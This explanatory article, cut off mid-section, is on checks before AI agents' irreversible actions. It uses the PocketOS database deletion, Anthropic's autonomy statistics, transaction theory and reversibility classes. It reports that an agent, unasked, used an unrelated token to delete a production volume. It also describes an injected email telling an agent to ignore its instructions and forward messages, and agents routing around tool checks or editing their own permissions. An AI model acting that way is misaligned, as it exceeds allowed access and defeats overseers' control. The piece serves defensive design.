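# Human oversight of AI agents whose actions take effect with no later check

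## How an AI agent's decision becomes an effect in the world

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, call online services and send messages. Most of today's agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, using them to write and maintain code, and businesses have begun to use them for customer service, sales and finance. Human oversight of an agent means that a person can see what it is doing and can stop or correct it.

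Chatbots came with a form of human oversight that nobody had to design, because a person has to carry out what the chatbot suggests. If someone asks a chatbot how to free up space on a server and it answers with a command, nothing happens to the server until the person runs that command. The person may be careless or may not understand the command, but they still decide whether to run it. An agent given the same request can run the command itself, and the user may not see it until afterward. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a self-directed loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs human input.

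### One tool call, stage by stage

A tool call is one request by the agent to run a tool with stated arguments. For example, an employee might ask an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. After reading the hotel receipt, the model makes a tool call to submit it. The call is only text that names a tool, such as "submit expense", and gives the amount, vendor and category, so nothing outside the agent has changed yet.

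The text of the model's tool call goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. In OpenAI's coding agent, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model reasons about each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop is over. So the harness is the first component that can block a call or hold it until a person answers.

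If the harness runs the call, the request usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that shows the expense system that the sender may make such requests. The expense system checks whether the credential is valid, but it cannot check why the sender made the request. If the credential is valid, the system files the claim. This is an external effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own working state. The harness then passes the system's reply to the model as more text, and the loop repeats. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, before the user's next message.

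A check can go in four places on this path. The easiest is the agent's instructions, where a developer can write that the agent must never submit an expense without the user's confirmation. Anthropic counts such instructions as part of the harness, but it helps to separate them from the harness's software, which can enforce a rule. If the model misjudges the situation, it can break a written instruction and the call will still go out.

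An attacker can also direct an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox where one email contains a command to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The model receives both the developer's rules and the attacker's email as text, and a vulnerable model may follow the email.

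A check in the harness doesn't depend on the model's good judgment in the same way. If the harness holds every outgoing email for approval, that includes any malicious ones. But it can only hold actions that pass through it, and it may not have enough information to predict what a command will do to the resource it acts on. The service that manages the resource has that information or can get it. It can check whether a database is in use, ask for a second confirmation or delay a deletion for two days. The last opportunity for oversight is review after the action, using logs, alerts and backups. This can limit or repair the damage, but only after the effect has happened.

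### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent's call went through this whole path and nothing stopped it. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used Cursor, a coding tool from a third company. On 24 April (the date in the AI Incident Database), a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that its customers relied on.

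PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after, before anyone had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both had reasons to put the blame elsewhere, so the main sequence of events is somewhat more credible because they agree on it and print the same command.

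The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage unit that held the database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

Crane writes that PocketOS's project configuration included explicit safety rules. When he questioned the agent afterwards, it quoted one that prohibited running destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly requested them. As quoted, though, that rule was about commands in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. Crane calls the agent's reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model will readily produce a plausible account of itself when someone demands an explanation. The episode does support Crane's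 conclusion that system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) are "advisory, not enforcing".

The harness's role is the least clear part of the incident, because neither Crane nor Abdelwahab states which mode Cursor was in. Cursor's *Terminal* documentation page, as it stood about two weeks after the incident, describes three modes. Cursor could run commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks they can reach; ask before every command; or run everything without asking. The sandbox would not have kept the agent from finding a credential, because it let commands read the whole filesystem. It would probably have stopped the deletion request, because it blocked network access by default, and Railway's address is not on the list of sites that Cursor allowed when a user switched the network on. But a user could still override the block or put a command on a list that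 skips the sandbox. The public accounts don't establish whether somebody loosened the settings, somebody approved the command, or the protection failed.

The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest scope available, though he concedes that the token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious. They are partly discussing different kinds of limits. Crane also wanted limits by type of operation, so that a token for changing domain names could not delete a volume, while the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict which part of the account a token can reach.

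The request arrived with a valid token, and Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it requests) carried it out at once. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the company would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours and offered an undo button. The API had always carried out any request that came with a valid credential. That suited deployment scripts well enough, because a person writes a script in advance and can read it before it runs, but the agent composed its request on the spot.

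The call took nine seconds and appeared to delete the volume's backups too. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. The deletion was reversible if one counts only the data, but not if one also counts Saturday's disruption.

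### How often anyone stands in between

PocketOS is a single case, and it is famous because it went badly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines ordinary use through a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation around it. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they validated the classifications against internal data where they could.

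By this count, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, typically something like sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. In validation, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none, because a transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, as when an agent moderates users' messages. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound. The estimates can also err in the other direction, since a customer's staff may review the agent's work somewhere Anthropic can't see. The standard of being involved "in some way" is also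 loose, as it includes a person who set the task and is following along, whether or not they approved the particular call. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible is a small share, but it comes to about 8,000 calls in this sample alone, and the sample is a small part of one company's traffic. That traffic has also been growing. In a later report on Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If the number of calls doubles and the percentage stays the same, the number of irreversible actions also doubles.

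The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, not of agents. The researchers sampled calls, so an agent that makes many calls counts for more than one that makes few, and software work, with its long runs of file edits, made up nearly half the total. If one coding agent makes 984 file edits, all of which its owner can undo, and eight customer service agents each look up one record and send one email that can't be taken back, then only 0.8% of the 1,000 calls are irreversible, but eight of the nine agents have taken an irreversible action. Anthropic lists the overrepresentation of agents that make many calls among the study's limitations. Its data can't show the share per deployment because the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session.

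The classification is unreliable for mistakes like the one at PocketOS, because Claude could judge a call only from its surrounding context. If an agent wrongly treats a volume as a test volume, the context will tend to suggest that it is one, and a classifier could well mark the deletion as harmless. Other errors would inflate the count, since some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

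### From approving to interrupting

The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, so they could see how users' habits changed. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

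Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it fits the way people come to supervise a competent colleague. But there are less reassuring explanations. As The Decoder points out, even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone, and the data don't show whether a user is watching and content or has stepped away. Some users may have stopped approving steps because they had stopped reading the requests. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Both are mostly ways of steering the agent. An interruption also has to come in time, so it works well when an agent takes a wrong turn in a long coding task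 but would have been useless against a nine-second deletion.

The baseline for that comparison has since changed. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run in auto mode unless the user had set another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In this mode, a classifier screens the tool calls. Cursor version 3.5 deprecated the mode that asked before every command, and an automated review became the default, according to Cursor's *Terminal integration*.

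The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Most of these pauses had little to do with preventing harm. In 35% of them the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. In another 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, as the agent at PocketOS could have done when its credential failed. The researchers warn that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and we can't tell from the number of pauses how often it should have stopped but didn't.

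## The point of no return, and the argument for a check before it

Whether an interruption comes in time depends on two moments that are easy to confuse. The final step is the last act needed to bring about an external effect. After it, the effect follows without any further decision unless someone intervenes. The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can restore the previous state without unacceptable expense, effort or harm.

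In the PocketOS deletion, the final step and the point of no return seemed to coincide. Under Railway's new 48-hour delay, the agent's request would still be the final step, but the point of no return would come two days later, so someone who looked at the account the next morning could still save the database.

The point of no return can also come before the final step. Suppose an AI purchasing agent accepts a supplier's binding offer on Monday and pays on Friday. The transfer is the final step, but the company committed itself on Monday. If the agent first asks for approval on Friday, the reviewer must choose between paying and breaking a contract.

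The point of no return depends partly on what people judge to be an "acceptable cost", so they can place it differently. After the PocketOS deletion, it was too late to help Saturday's customers but not to recover the data.

### How database engineers met the problem

Database engineers ran into this decades before AI agents, because their programs also did things that a computer couldn't take back. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no effect. If a bank's computer crashes after debiting one account and before crediting another, the system undoes the debit. That only works for actions that a system can undo, so Gray divided actions into three categories:

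- **Unprotected** actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need undoing.
- **Protected** actions, such as ordinary database updates, are ones the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails.
- **Real** actions are ones that nobody can undo. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits, meaning its outcome is settled. Until then, the system only keeps a list of planned actions. If the transaction fails, the system discards the list, and no cash has left the machine.

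When a transaction spans several computers, they have to agree on the outcome. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks each computer whether it is ready, and one that says yes can no longer back out. Each computer therefore passes its own point of no return before the coordinator makes the final decision. Gray compares this to a wedding, where the couple say "I do" before the minister pronounces them married.

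Research on crash recovery produced a related idea. Long-running programs save copies of their state, called checkpoints, and go back to one after a failure. In 2002, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues pointed out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that the outside world can't be rolled back with them. A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before the system releases any output, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, a requirement known as the output commit problem. Solving this problem protects against crashes but not bad decisions, so a system could solve it perfectly and still pay the wrong person. Agents need a check at the same point, just before release, on whether the action should be taken at all.

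The third idea comes from transactions that span independent databases, such as those of a bank, an airline and a car rental firm. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, built such transactions from parts that are compensatable, meaning a later action can make up for them, or retriable, meaning they will succeed if repeated often enough. Some parts are neither. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, call such a part a pivot and give the example of buying a nonrefundable plane ticket. A refund can't make up for the purchase, and retrying a failed purchase may not help because the flight may have sold out.

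Zhang and colleagues credit Mehrotra and colleagues with the rule that a transaction may contain at most one pivot. If it had two, the first could succeed and the second fail, leaving the system unable to finish or go back. The compensatable parts come first, then the pivot, then the retriable parts. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, current guidance for cloud developers, describes the pivot as the point of no return, after which the system must complete the remaining steps. When an agent books a trip, the purchase to check is the ticket, though the last step may be reserving a seat in an airport limousine.

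### Four hard cases

Some mail services hold an email briefly, for example for thirty seconds, before sending it. The agent's call is the final step, since the message will go unless someone cancels it, but the point of no return comes when the message leaves. This follows Gray's rule for real actions, but the delay only allows time for a check and achieves nothing if nobody looks at the queue. The agent may also carry on as though the message had been sent. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that can hold an agent's effects and release them later, therefore requires the monitor to notify the agent when it refuses one.

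*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's merge into a protected branch as its main example of an irreversible action. Merging adds a proposed change to a project's main code, and git keeps the old version. Whether the merge can be undone depends on how the project deploys code. If merging automatically puts the new code into service, the merge is the final step before the code runs, and the point of no return comes when that code does something git can't reverse, such as charging customers' cards. If a person starts each deployment, a programmer can revert the merge before then. The agent's tool call may be identical in both projects, so a check that reads only the call can't distinguish them.

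When a payment settles the next day, submitting it is the final step, but the point of no return comes when the bank stops accepting cancellations, which may be well before settlement. The payer can sometimes get the money back even later, but Zhang and colleagues show why this is unreliable. If the recipient of a $100 deposit withdraws the money, reversing the deposit could push the account below zero, which the bank's rules may forbid. Recovery then depends on what the recipient does, and the payer may not find out when it has become impossible. It is safer to plan for the earliest moment at which that could happen.

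An agent can disclose a secret in pieces. Suppose an outsider asks a company's agent which city a confidential merger partner is based in, then what it makes, and a week later how many people it employs. None of the answers names the partner, but together they may fit only one company. The answer that rules out the last alternative completes the disclosure, although it looks as harmless as the others, and by then nobody can take the earlier answers back. A check that judges each message separately would let them all through. The monitor in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) takes as input both the current event and the record of earlier ones. A check against this kind of leak needs at least those two inputs and a rule for deciding when the answers together reveal too much.

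### The argument

The case for checking beforehand rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can withdraw some external effects once they have happened.
2. With some agents, nobody and nothing judges whether the action should go ahead between the tool call and such an effect.
3. A review that takes place after the effect can't prevent it.
4. An instruction that the agent may ignore isn't a barrier.

A check meant to prevent an irreversible effect must come before the point of no return and be able to block the action. An alert before a deletion isn't enough if it gives no one a way to stop the deletion, and a veto issued afterward is too late.

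This conclusion doesn't imply that every action needs a check, that a person has to do the checking, or that logs and backups are useless. It also leaves open how early the check should come. *Cordon* (2026) sorts existing defenses by stage, from those that act before the agent plans anything to those that repair or audit afterwards. The early ones can block an effect before it does damage, while the later ones can examine more of what the agent actually did but may come too late to prevent the damage. This trade-off favors checking as late as possible before the point of no return.

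### Objections

The argument for a check beforehand requires only that some effects be irreversible. This is its easiest premise to attack, because most tool calls are easy to undo, and a company with good backups may spend less on repairing occasional mistakes than on checking everything. That is a good reason to leave most calls unchecked. But as Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design*, neither a better planner nor a more capable model can unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment.

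Repair can also be harder than expected. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that restoring an old state can overwrite changes other people have made since, that the repair can itself fail, and that sometimes only manual intervention will work. It advises developers to schedule irreversible steps only after all critical validations have succeeded. Research on agents has paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it coded, though a count of publications is weak evidence about the systems companies run.

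An action can be unsafe even if a person approved the agent's plan, because the facts can change before the agent acts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and is ready for promotion. If the snapshot later fails another validation, a plan that was sensible when someone approved it becomes unsafe.

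Some changes don't affect the decision, however. An audit might give the snapshot a new version number but leave it just as fit for promotion. A guard that compares version numbers would block the agent after either the audit or the failed validation, while one that tests the facts governing promotion would block it only after the failed validation. So approving a plan can be enough if something confirms, at the moment of the write, that the facts behind the approval still hold, though that confirmation is itself a check before the point of no return.

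Liability is the best argument against the premise that later review can't prevent harm. If a company expects a review to assign blame and make it pay for the damage its agent does, it has a reason to be careful beforehand. Much of ordinary life works this way. Nobody approves a delivery driver's turns in advance. Gray notes that even a binding contract doesn't physically stop anyone from breaking it, and lists legal redress among the ways to put a bad transaction right.

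But liability influences the people who deploy the agent, not the agent while it is composing a request. A careful company will respond to the threat of a lawsuit by narrowing the agent's permissions or installing a gate, so liability gives companies a reason to build the check but doesn't replace it. Liability also works badly when an anonymous attacker is responsible, when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or when several companies share the blame, as at PocketOS.

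A developer might say that a good model follows instructions nearly all the time, and that no check is perfect either. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training alone can't guarantee that a model will tell its owner's commands from an attacker's text, because an attacker can imitate any textual feature the model might use to separate them. They only sketch a proof, and they accept that training can reduce the number of successful attacks. Their argument rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that failures are common.

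The stronger reason not to rely on instructions is that they tend to fail when the agent's judgement does. If an agent mistakes a production database for a test copy, an instruction never to delete production data won't help, because the agent won't apply it to that database. A separate check that looks up the database's status can still catch the mistake. The check will also miss some cases, but not necessarily the ones the agent gets wrong.

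The last objection is that, even if the premises are right, delay also does harm. If an agent freezes stolen payment cards, the thief can keep using them while the agent waits for approval. Engineers have long taken such delay into account. Elnozahy and colleagues list the time between issuing an output and releasing it as one of two measures of the overhead of protection, along with the slowdown of the system.

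A check doesn't have to be slow. A program can compare a payment with a limit almost instantly, and *Kairos* argues that validating effects when they are due for release adds less overhead than blocking them when the agent proposes them, as long as violations are rare. Deferring the check helps less when the agent's next step depends on the effect, such as when it needs a reply to an email that the monitor is holding.

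Waiting can also be irreversible. If an agent misses a filing deadline because nobody approved the filing, the company loses its chance to file. The argument for a check before the point of no return can't settle such cases, because neither acting nor waiting can be undone. Someone has to decide in advance whether it would be worse to act wrongly or to wait too long, and let the agent act within that decision.

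### Where the check sits and who performs it

People often confuse where an oversight check sits with who or what makes the decision. "Human in the loop" describes only who decides. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub typically held the session token that authorized it, so approving and acting went together. Now the agent's process may hold the credential while a person reviews the proposed change in another window, and the agent can merge the code without waiting for an answer.

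In their own design, the decision can come from a person, an earlier decision that still applies, or an automatic rule. A separate component, the only one with the credential, acts only after finding a valid record of the decision. The source of the decision affects how often a person has to look, but not where the action stops. A company can therefore decide where actions stop before it decides how much to automate.

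### The reference monitor

The standard account of what makes a check before the point of no return trustworthy comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force that considered computers shared by people with different security clearances. The report assumed that a malicious user might have legitimate access and run any program they liked. An AI agent with a command line is in a similar position, and the danger is much the same whether the agent has made a mistake or an attacker has misled it.

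Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- **It must always run.** If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- **It must be tamper-proof.** If a user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
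- **It must be small enough to verify.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases and always runs.

Anderson used these conditions to show what was wrong with a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but the supervisor, which handled input and output for those programs, ran mostly with that check suspended. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the conditions, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

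The conditions suit AI agents because they assume nothing about how the agent behaves. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* proves that the actions its monitor allows will satisfy the stated rules, whatever the agent proposes. The proof does assume, however, that the monitor intercepts every relevant event and interprets it correctly.

In practice, it is hard to ensure that every action passes through the check. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents and found that they checked file paths in one tool but not in another, so an agent could use the shell to complete a write that its file tool had refused. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' tool use, withdraws an earlier claim to cover all 123 routes from the agent to the system. A new count found 59 routes, 43 of them with a check. One remedy, used in *Stop Means Stop*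 (2026), is to set network rules that let tool processes reach only the machine that runs the check.

Even an ordinary setup can allow tampering. If the harness reads the agent's permissions from a file in a project folder that the agent may edit, the agent can change its own permissions. As for size, *Ring-0 by Default* cites seL4, an operating system kernel, as evidence that a real system can be small and simple enough for people to show that it is correct.

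Neither a large language model nor a person can meet that last condition, but either can make the decision that a small program then enforces. The program can guarantee that nothing happens without a decision, but not that the decision is right.

Anderson's conditions also don't determine what the rules should be. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the idea of a reference monitor doesn't specify which approvals and evidence an action requires, and Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that an authorized action can still do harm. As far as the public accounts show, Railway's credential check ran on the PocketOS request and the agent didn't tamper with it, but the rule that the check enforced allowed the deletion.

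## Which effects can be undone, and how

A better rule than Railway's would let an agent make changes that someone can reverse, but would stop it before it makes any others. Writing such a rule means sorting actions by how far people can undo them. This is hard, partly because "undo" can mean either restoring exactly what was there before or doing something further to make up for the change.

### Restoration and compensation

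Exact restoration has three requirements, according to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*:

- **A record.** A version history, or a copy made before the action, must hold the prior state in full.
- **Authority.** The party taking the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help.
- **No outside exposure.** No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

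An effect is restorable if there is a record of the earlier state and whoever runs the agent can write that state back before outsiders see the change. An audit log may supply only the record. The PocketOS deletion was not restorable by this test, because only Railway could write the data back and rental firms had already seen the gap in their bookings.

Compensation is a weaker standard. It requires a further action that brings things to a state the affected party accepts as equivalent, at a limited cost that someone can know in advance. If an agent charges a customer twice, a refund returns the money, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. So a refund button doesn't show that a charge is compensable. Someone also has to state which effects the refund doesn't fix and whether they are acceptable.

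In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. The case shouldn't count as a deletion by an AI agent, because TV4 investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The newspaper Aftonbladet had cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent, which the production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*).

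The backup had failed, so nobody could restore the edit. The raw footage survived, so the producers could compensate for the loss by cutting the whole season again, but this was expensive, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Before the loss, anyone who asked whether the edit could be recovered would probably have heard that there was a backup.

People also disagree about which effects can be compensated for. Zhai and colleagues use four classes (no change to the world, reversible, compensable and irreversible) and count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message afterwards. A correction will usually fix a wrong meeting time, but it won't help if the email included everyone's salaries. A "send email" tool can send either message, so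 its label has to assume the worse case or depend on the content.

### Sagas

Compensation became a standard technique in databases because long all-or-nothing transactions tie up database resources and delay the shorter, more common ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that if the whole saga doesn't complete, compensating transactions make up for the parts that did.

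Microsoft illustrates this with a customer who wants to fly from Seattle to London, on to Paris and home again. The travel site takes five steps:

1. It books the flight from Seattle to London.
2. It books the flight from London to Paris.
3. It books the flight from Paris to Seattle.
4. It reserves a hotel room in London.
5. It reserves a hotel room in Paris.

As each step completes, the system records how to undo it. If the Paris hotel turns out to be full, the system can work backwards through the record, canceling the London room, then the flight home, then the flight to Paris and finally the flight to London. Often, though, it shouldn't undo everything. Microsoft notes that one failed step doesn't always call for that, and a traveler with three good flights would probably prefer another hotel.

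The cancellations also have to finish even if the program crashes. If it stops after canceling the room and one flight, the customer still has two flights booked for a canceled trip. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, write that many developers can build a saga but few get it right when the server crashes. Their remedy is to save each completed step in durable storage so that the system can resume where it stopped. This is a reason to keep an agent's list of cancellations in ordinary software rather than in the model's own running account of what it has done.

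A compensation also has to reverse the agent's own change rather than restore the old value. If a hotel has ten free rooms, an agent books one by mistake, and another customer then books one, eight are left. Restoring the saved value of ten would erase the other customer's booking, so the compensation should add one to the current number instead.

Other changes have no such simple inverse. Stonebraker and colleagues give the example of a mistaken 10% raise, followed by a $5 raise that someone else gives the same employee. If the employee earned $1,000 a week, the two raises bring the pay to $1,105, and without the mistaken one it would be $1,005. Subtracting the $100 that the mistaken raise added gives the right answer, while dividing by 1.1 gives $1,004.55. But if the second raise had been 5% instead of $5, the pay would now be $1,155 and should be $1,050. In that case dividing by 1.1 gives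 the right answer, while subtracting $100 gives $1,055. An undo rule written in advance can therefore be correct for one later change and incorrect for another.

Stonebraker and colleagues' standard is that the final state should match what would have happened if the mistaken workflow had never started and everyone else's had run as usual. They acknowledge that compensation doesn't guarantee this. If the agent's mistaken booking took the last room and the hotel turned another customer away, canceling frees the room but doesn't bring that customer back.

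They are more optimistic about money, stating that electronic transfers can always be reversed because the system only has to undo an addition and a subtraction. This is true for the payer's side, but Zhang and colleagues showed that the recipient's side is harder to undo because the recipient may already have spent the money.

All of this takes work. In the experience of Stonebraker and colleagues, about 10% of a business application's code handles the normal path, and the other 90% handles errors and surprises. A company that gives an agent a new tool has usually written the code for the normal path but may not have written much of the code for errors and surprises.

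### Five classes for an agent's tools

The designer of a saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the information about recovery has to be attached to the tools. Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes for this purpose, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent, within a stated boundary | Act |
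| R1, restorable | All three requirements for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time |
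| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

A person can still authorize an R4 action. The classes also do not measure severity, since a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

The class of a call depends on its arguments as well as its tool. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and rules can lower the class for narrowly defined safe calls. Beginning with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, isn't enough to lower a database query's class, because the query can also call functions that change data. A tool the classifier doesn't recognize counts as R4.

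An operator can also lower an action to R1 by saving the prior state, but the save must succeed before the call. Otherwise, the original class applies. No backup can lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier checks only that a save has been declared and confirmed. It does not make the backup or ensure that it is complete, so both must be done separately.

With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labeled 333 tools R0 (changes nothing), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore irreversible, judged by their worst effect. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible is consistent with this, because Anthropic counted calls rather than tools and classified each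 call in context rather than by its worst possible effect. An agent may have a tool for sending email but use it once for every hundred files it reads.

#### Checking the labels

MCP already has a simpler system. A tool's developer can attach hints that indicate, among other things, whether the tool is read-only, is destructive or reaches outside parties. Under the protocol's specification, these hints are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes and could compare the results with their own classification for 481 tools. The two classifications differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. Some differences were inevitable because the hints cannot express compensation.

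For 61 tools, the disagreement would change whether the agent needs approval. The hints would require approval for 41 tools that the registry would allow without it. The registry would require approval for the other 20, but the hints would not. The hints label 10 of those 20 as read-only, while the registry labels them irreversible.

The registry's labels are only drafts, so none of this shows that the hints are wrong. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and declined to rate two for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, his rating matched the draft label for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. His review was not independent, because he is one of the authors and, for 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches.

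The 51% match rate understates overall agreement because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, whose labels were in dispute. Sufi agreed with 58 of 68 labels at the ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but only 17 of 80 in between. If he had agreed at the same rates across the whole registry, the match rate would have been about 74%.

The middle of the scale matters most for oversight, though. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Of its 31 tools, Sufi kept one in R1 and moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and five to irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to unstated assumptions about who might have observed the change and who can carry out the recovery. Those are two of the three requirements for restoration, and a tool's description usually doesn't show either.

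#### Replaying old runs

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how a gate based on the classes would behave by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Once the agent had read any data in a session, the gate treated every later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list. For comparison, they applied to the same runs a simple rule that requires approval before every write.

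Injected attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie 29 of these successes to a particular action. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, and the simple rule would have paused 18. But the 11 extra cases all depend on treating web page fetches as a way to leak data, which is reasonable because an agent can put a secret into the address it requests. When the researchers treated fetching as ordinary reading, the gate, like the simple rule, would have paused 18. The comparison is therefore better evidence about web access than about reversibility classes.

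In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each. Waghmare and Sufi had hypothesized that the gate would make fewer requests. The result suggests that sorting actions by reversibility may not spare people from frequent prompts. Backing up files before the agent appended to them barely helped, removing one request from the runs without an attack and 14 from the runs with attacks.

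A replay also can't show how a person would have answered, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. "Paused 29 of 29" means someone would have had the chance to stop those attacks.

### What happens when somebody runs the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works, using small files, databases and web forms they made for this purpose. The tests are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often recovery fails, but one counterexample is enough to show that a label such as "restorable" needs a condition.

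In the file tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

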